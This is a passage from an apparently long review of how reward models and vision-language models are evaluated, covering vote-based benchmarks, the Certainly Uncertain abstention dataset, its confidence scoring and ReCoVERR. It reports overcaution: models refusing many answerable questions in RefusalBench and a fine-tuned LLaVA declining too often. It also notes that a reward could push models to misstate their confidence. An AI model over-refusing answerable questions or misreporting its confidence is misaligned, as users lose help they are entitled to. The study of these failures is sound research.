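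Researchers have also built more specialized tests. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026) lists benchmarks for long documents, mathematics and individual users' preferences. It's not clear that specialization helps much. For counseling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.70 between its own scores and best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. Judging by the statistics, the comparison included only nine reward models, too few for that difference to mean anything. Individual preferences are harder to predict. Even the purpose-built *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with results after PPO.

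Judging answers that involve images is still harder than judging text. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 expert-labelled comparisons, on which the best models reached 72% accuracy. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) adds tasks in which models create or edit images. In the paper's January 2026 version, Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge, with 76.3% accuracy compared with over 90% for people. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the team removed pairs on which the annotators clearly disagreed.

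Surface cues also mislead these judges. On reasoning problems where one answer contained a picture and the other was only text, GPT-5 chose correctly 88% of the time when the better answer had the picture and 39% of the time when it didn't.

Hu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between seven judges' benchmark scores and how well the judges picked the best of eight answers. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found no such relationship among their own reward models. Two of these models, trained on separate parts of the same data, scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the first Multimodal RewardBench. On a test of hallucination, where a model describes things that aren't in the image, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%. On reasoning, the first model scored higher, with 63.4% to the second's 56.8%.

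Li and colleagues then trained another reward model on a captioning model's mistakes. It scored lower on a standard benchmark than the reward models it replaced, which had brought no gain. But the captions it picked mentioned fewer absent objects, an improvement of 5.1 points. Its training labels came from the same measure of absent objects, so the captions may not be more accurate in other ways.

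These findings are compatible if benchmarks can separate weak judges from strong ones but can't rank close rivals. AI2's 113 reward models varied widely, whereas Li and colleagues compared closely matched ones. A developer choosing among the top few models on a leaderboard is also comparing close rivals. Finer tests may help. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which people ranked eight answers to each of 240 image prompts, while earlier image benchmarks had only pairs of answers.

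### Votes in place of verified answers

Malik and colleagues chose verified answers because preferences are subjective. But many requests people make to chatbots have no verifiable answer, and developers often rely on votes for these. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

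*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), on which Chandu is third of nine authors, is a cheaper substitute. It has 1,024 difficult tasks from WildChat, and a language model grades the answers with a checklist of five to ten questions written for each task. The checklist for an essay about the G20 summit includes whether it has more than 1,200 words and whether its language is beautiful and poetic, and the second question is a matter of taste.

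Among top-ranking chatbots, WildBench's comparison score correlated at 0.98 with the Chatbot Arena ratings, and its individual grades correlated at 0.95. To counter the judge's bias toward long answers, Lin and colleagues turn a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. They say people who want concise answers can lower this limit if they accept a weaker match with Arena's human votes. This suggests that voters prefer longer answers too. If so, a benchmark that matched their votes perfectly would reproduce that bias.

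*WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to vision-language models. Chandu is not among the six authors listed on the June 2024 version. Users upload an image, chat with two models and vote for one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The site had gathered 8,076 votes, 1,326 of which marked both answers as bad. On a sample of 100, two experts agreed with the users 72.5% of the time on average.

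The team also picked 500 of the users' questions for an automatic benchmark, in which GPT-4o compares each model's answers with those of Claude 3 Sonnet. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by votes. The rankings can agree this closely even though single votes are unreliable, because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of votes. Errors that most voters share don't cancel out, and if GPT-4o makes them too, the correlation will be just as high.

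The team's experts also annotated 50 questions by hand for a separate hidden set. One of these, which they published, shows how voting for an answer differs from checking it. The user provides an image of a sudoku grid and asks for the first row as text, with zeros for the empty cells. GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and LLaVA each gave a confident string of digits. All three answers were wrong, but a voter could still have picked a favorite among them.

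## When a vision-language model should say it does not know

A model that cannot read the digits in a sudoku grid helps its user more by saying so than by guessing. Declining to answer because the answer is too uncertain is called abstention. In *Certainly Uncertain* (July 2024), Chandu, Linjie Li and colleagues built a dataset of about 178,000 questions about images to test and teach abstention. Half of the questions have a definite answer, and the right reply to the rest is some version of "I don't know". Chandu and Li contributed equally to the paper.

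### Five kinds of unanswerable question

The dataset is based on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as that of a coin toss, comes from unpredictability in the thing itself, and more information would not remove it. Chandu and Li's team divides these into five categories. The examples below come from the team's instructions to GPT-4 for writing questions.

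| Category | Type | Why there is no definite answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Epistemic | It takes facts from outside the image | How many calories are in this lunch? |
| Complexity | Epistemic | Working it out is too laborious | How many tree leaves are in the picture? |
| Extraneous | Epistemic | The thing in question is missing | What color is the car? (There is no car.) |
| Temporal | Aleatoric | It depends on other moments in time | Are the two riders going to fall? |
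| Ambiguity | Aleatoric | It has several possible readings | What is the giraffe doing? (There are two.) |

The table misclassifies ambiguity. By the paper's own definition it is epistemic, because the uncertainty is gone once the user explains which giraffe they mean. Dynamic grounding, in which an agent asks "which rack?" before acting, is also meant for this situation. The temporal category has a similar problem. One of its example questions is whether a clock on a shelf still works, and a second photograph taken a few minutes later would settle that.

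The paper's introduction uses "extraneous" to mean that necessary details are missing from the image, but the section that defines the categories uses it to mean the ability to disregard irrelevant things in the image. Only the first description fits the data. Even then, a model that replies "I don't see a car" may not be uncertain. It is correcting a false premise, which is a form of noncompliance.

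*VLM-UQBench* (2026) criticizes the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as a poor fit for vision-language models, and instead sorts uncertainty by whether it comes from the image, the text or the combination of the two. That seems more useful in practice because the remedy depends on the source, such as a better photo when the image is blurred or a clarifying question when the text is unclear.

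### Making the questions in pairs

Each unanswerable question is paired with an answerable one, so a model that always declines gets only about half of the questions right. For every category except extraneous, GPT-4 wrote one answerable and one unanswerable question from a detailed description of a photograph. The question about leaves, for instance, is paired with one about how many animal legs are present, whose answer is eight.

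For the extraneous category, the team kept the question and changed the image. A language model or existing annotations identified the object the question depends on, then one model outlined it and another erased it and filled the gap with plausible background. For part of the data, GPT-4V then compared the two images and wrote a new question answerable only from the original.

One of the authors checked 6,000 extraneous test items and threw out about 1,200, for example because the object was still visible after the erasing step. The paper describes no such check for the training data or for the roughly 20,000 test questions written from captions. Some of those labels may be wrong, since a detail missing from the caption may be visible in the photo. One of the worked examples given to GPT-4 pairs the giraffe question with an answerable question about people riding elephants, who don't appear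 in that caption.

Edited images can also reveal which questions are unanswerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that in TUBench, a different dataset whose makers blanked out table cells, a simple classifier could spot the unanswerable items with over 99% accuracy without seeing the question. *HumblePRM* (2026) similarly objects that a training method that adds noise to clear images teaches the model to connect damaged pixels with low confidence, instead of recognizing when an image doesn't show enough to answer a question.

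Chandu and colleagues anticipated this problem and also tried erasing irrelevant objects, which left the question answerable. They saw no significant change in performance, which is reassuring, though they don't give the figures. The other four categories use unedited photographs, so the question's wording is more likely to reveal that it is unanswerable. For example, a question about whether someone is "going to" do something is probably unanswerable whatever the picture shows.

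GPT-4V, the strongest model they tested, reached 71.7% accuracy on a sample of 100 questions per category. It did better on the epistemic questions (78.6%) than on the aleatoric ones (61.3%). The open models ranged from 47.5% to 66.6%.

GPT-4V also failed some unanswerable questions that it had written itself. The team compares this to the hypothesis in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), which Chandu co-authored, that a model's ability to generate something may not depend on an equal ability to understand it. Another, simpler explanation is that GPT-4V is told to make the question unanswerable when writing it, but has to notice the problem without a hint when answering.

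### A score that combines accuracy and confidence

Ordinary accuracy ignores how sure a model was. Calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, has the opposite limitation. A model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not much use. Chandu and colleagues therefore propose *confidence-weighted accuracy*. If an answer earns credit c, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model's confidence is q, then

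score = c × q if c is above 0, and −q if c is 0

To measure the model's confidence, q, they ask it whether its own answer is correct and compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.9, and a wrong one at the same confidence scores −0.9.

The confidence-weighted score can distinguish between models with similar accuracy. Two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, were trained differently and had accuracies of 78.3% and 79.5%, but their confidence-weighted scores were 42.5 and 31.9. The second version was much worse calibrated.

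However, the score doesn't reward honest confidence. The paper does not include the following calculation, but it is short. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, with full credit if it is right and none if it is wrong. The expected score is

p × q − (1 − p) × q = (2p − 1)q

This is linear in q, so the best confidence to report is 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it. If p is one half, every report has an expected score of zero. Apart from that tie, reporting p itself is best only when p is 0 or 1. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.28 if it reports 70% confidence, but 0.40 if it reports 100%.

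Half credit moves the switching point but doesn't change the all-or-nothing pattern. The Brier score, a standard alternative, subtracts the squared gap between q and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Its expected value is highest when q equals p, so a model with a 70% chance of being right would score best on average by reporting 70%.

This is a modest problem when the score is only used to compare finished models, since those models haven't been trained to exploit it. It becomes serious if the score is used as a training reward, which Chandu and colleagues suggest exploring. Adjusting the reported confidence to maximize that reward would push the model toward claiming either certainty or total doubt.

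### What training gained and what it cost

The team fine-tuned Qwen-VL-Chat, an open vision-language model, in several ways. "Ordinary data" in the table is LLaVA's own training set. AMBER tests for hallucination, and VQAv2 is a standard set of questions about images.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AMBER | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 0.79 | 87.7 | 73.0 |
| Ordinary data | 62.6 | 0.68 | 86.8 | 77.3 |
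| *Certainly Uncertain* data | 78.6 | 0.31 | 81.3 | 69.8 |
| Both | 79.7 | 0.37 | 85.9 | 77.3 |

Accuracy here is measured on the team's own test, and the calibration error is for "I don't know" cases. A calibration error of 0.79 means that confidence and accuracy were 79 percentage points apart on average. Training on ordinary data slightly lowered accuracy, so the gain came from the new questions and not from extra training in general. Some of the gain carried over to other researchers' tests. On UNK-VQA, which also mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 60.7%.

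DPO on the same data reached only 69.3%, and its calibration error was 0.78, almost the same as before training. This may be partly because the team used the two answers from each contrasting pair as the chosen and rejected answers. For questions written from captions, the rejected answer would then belong to a different question. If a user asks how many calories are in a lunch, "English meal" is easy to reject, so the model learns little from the comparison about when to abstain. A made-up calorie count would have been a better rejected answer.

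The largest drop in performance came when the team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the new data alone. Its VQAv2 score fell from 76.9 to 50.0, probably because it had learned to decline too often. When the team mixed in LLaVA's ordinary data, the score recovered to 77.4. The model still got better at declining the right questions, with accuracy on the *Certainly Uncertain* test rising from 48.6% to 79.5%. But its confidence became no more trustworthy, and its calibration error was 0.64, compared with 0.62 before.

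Qwen's performance on AMBER didn't recover fully even with mixed data. The team suspects that the dataset has too few questions about the attributes and relations of objects that aren't there.

### Looking for evidence before abstaining

*Certainly Uncertain* mostly tests whether a model can tell if a question is answerable, rather than whether it can recognize when it doesn't know the answer. Its score counts "I don't know" as wrong whenever the question is answerable, so a model that can't make out digits in an image gets no credit for that response. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024), on which Chandu is the last author, had addressed the case where a question is answerable but the model doesn't know the answer a few months earlier.

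In selective prediction, a system answers only if its confidence is above a threshold, which developers set to keep the error rate within a chosen limit. This can make a system abstain too often. With a 10% limit, the vision-language model BLIP2 answered just 4% of the questions in A-OKVQA, a test that requires common sense and outside knowledge. It abstained on 94% of the questions it would have answered correctly.

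The team's algorithm, ReCoVERR, gives a low-confidence answer a second chance:

1. It turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "the floor has two tile colors".
2. It collects general descriptions of the image from other vision models.
3. A language model writes ten related questions, such as what colors the tiles are, and the vision-language model answers them.
4. It keeps an answer as reliable if the model's confidence is at least 1 minus the tolerance, so 90% for a tolerance of 10%.
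5. It keeps a reliable answer as relevant if assuming the opposite would change the probability of the original statement by at least 0.2.
6. If the relevant evidence together makes the statement at least 90% probable, the system gives its original answer. Otherwise it asks more questions, and after ten rounds it abstains.

In the tile example, BLIP2 answered "two" with low confidence but was confident that the tiles were red and white, which confirms the answer. In another example, the model answered with 53% confidence that a bus had the colors of the British flag, but it was 93% confident that the bus was yellow and blue, so ReCoVERR abstained. It did not suggest Sweden or Ukraine instead, because it can only accept or withhold the model's first answer.

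According to the abstract, ReCoVERR answers up to 20% more questions without decreasing accuracy, but the detailed results are less favorable. The table shows two of the models, and its last column is calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Tolerance | Questions answered | Error rate | Errors among the added answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2, no extra calibration | 10% | 3.8% → 26.0% | 6.1% → 14.3% | 16% |
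| BLIP2, no extra calibration | 20% | 24.1% → 47.3% | 14.9% → 21.7% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 25.1% → 45.4% | 8.2% → 11.3% | 15% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 59.3% → 72.7% | 16.5% → 19.5% | 33% |

The error rate rose in all ten comparisons on A-OKVQA. It always exceeded the limit at the 10% tolerance, but stayed within the limit in four out of five cases at 20%. The error rate among the added answers exceeded the tolerance every time, although the algorithm is meant to keep it within that limit. The overall rate often stayed under 20% only because the original answers had an error rate low enough to offset the errors in the added ones.

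One likely reason is that each piece of evidence a conclusion depends on adds a chance of error. In a third example, the system used three pieces of evidence, with 95%, 80% and 86% confidence, to confirm that a meal suited a vegetarian. If the conclusion needed all three and their errors were independent, it would be right only 65% of the time. Poor calibration makes this worse, and so does accepting less certain evidence. When Srinivasan and colleagues accepted evidence at 50% confidence instead of 80%, the error rate of a calibrated BLIP2 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%.

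The added answers can still be useful. For LLaVA-1.5 at the 10% tolerance, between five and six of them were right for every one that was wrong. That is accurate enough for sorting holiday photos but not for checking a medicine label.

For questions about the future, a probability is often more useful than an answer or an abstention. *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues, 2024, with Chandu as third of five authors) tested how well language models forecast the outcome of a conversation while that outcome is still uncertain. The study used eight collections of negotiations and scored the forecasts with measures that take uncertainty into account. After fine-tuning, smaller open models could compete with untuned models ten times their size. A vision-language model could also give a likelihood, replying "probably not" when asked whether two riders will fall, though *Certainly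 Uncertain* treats declining as the correct response. Chandu and colleagues acknowledge that a best guess is sometimes more suitable and leave such cases to future work.

### Abstention and visual errors since 2025

Newer models still have this problem. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 language models on questions paired with ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed documents. With several documents, even the leading models chose the right reason for refusing less than half the time. Some also refused over 60% of the questions they could have answered. Larger models and longer reasoning didn't help, but training did, which agrees with the fine-tuning results in *Certainly Uncertain*. The test used only text, and choosing the right reason is harder than just declining.

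*TRAPSBench* (2026), which tested 16 vision-language models, concludes that they encode epistemic restraint but fail to express it. If so, a model may answer some questions despite internal signals that they are unanswerable. *Dr. No* (2026) tries to act on such signals directly, by adjusting the model's internal features to make it abstain.

One of the benchmarks in *Dr. No* uses a stricter score called dual accuracy, which gives credit only if the model answers a solvable question and abstains on its unsolvable counterpart. A model that always declines would score zero. *Certainly Uncertain* also pairs most of its questions but scores each one separately. Ignoring partial credit and the few unpaired questions, the fine-tuned Qwen's 78.6% could correspond to a dual accuracy from about 57% to 79%, depending on how many of its mistakes fall in the same pairs.

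Abstention training of this kind does little for a model that misreads a clear picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get every repeated try and close variant right. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

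These questions all have answers, so a dataset of unanswerable ones won't teach a model to spot its mistakes on them. Inconsistent answers could serve as a warning. VL-Uncertainty, a method that *HumblePRM* discusses, varies the image and the wording and measures how much the answers change. It would flag a model that counts four mugs on one try and five on the next, but would miss one that wrongly counts five every time.
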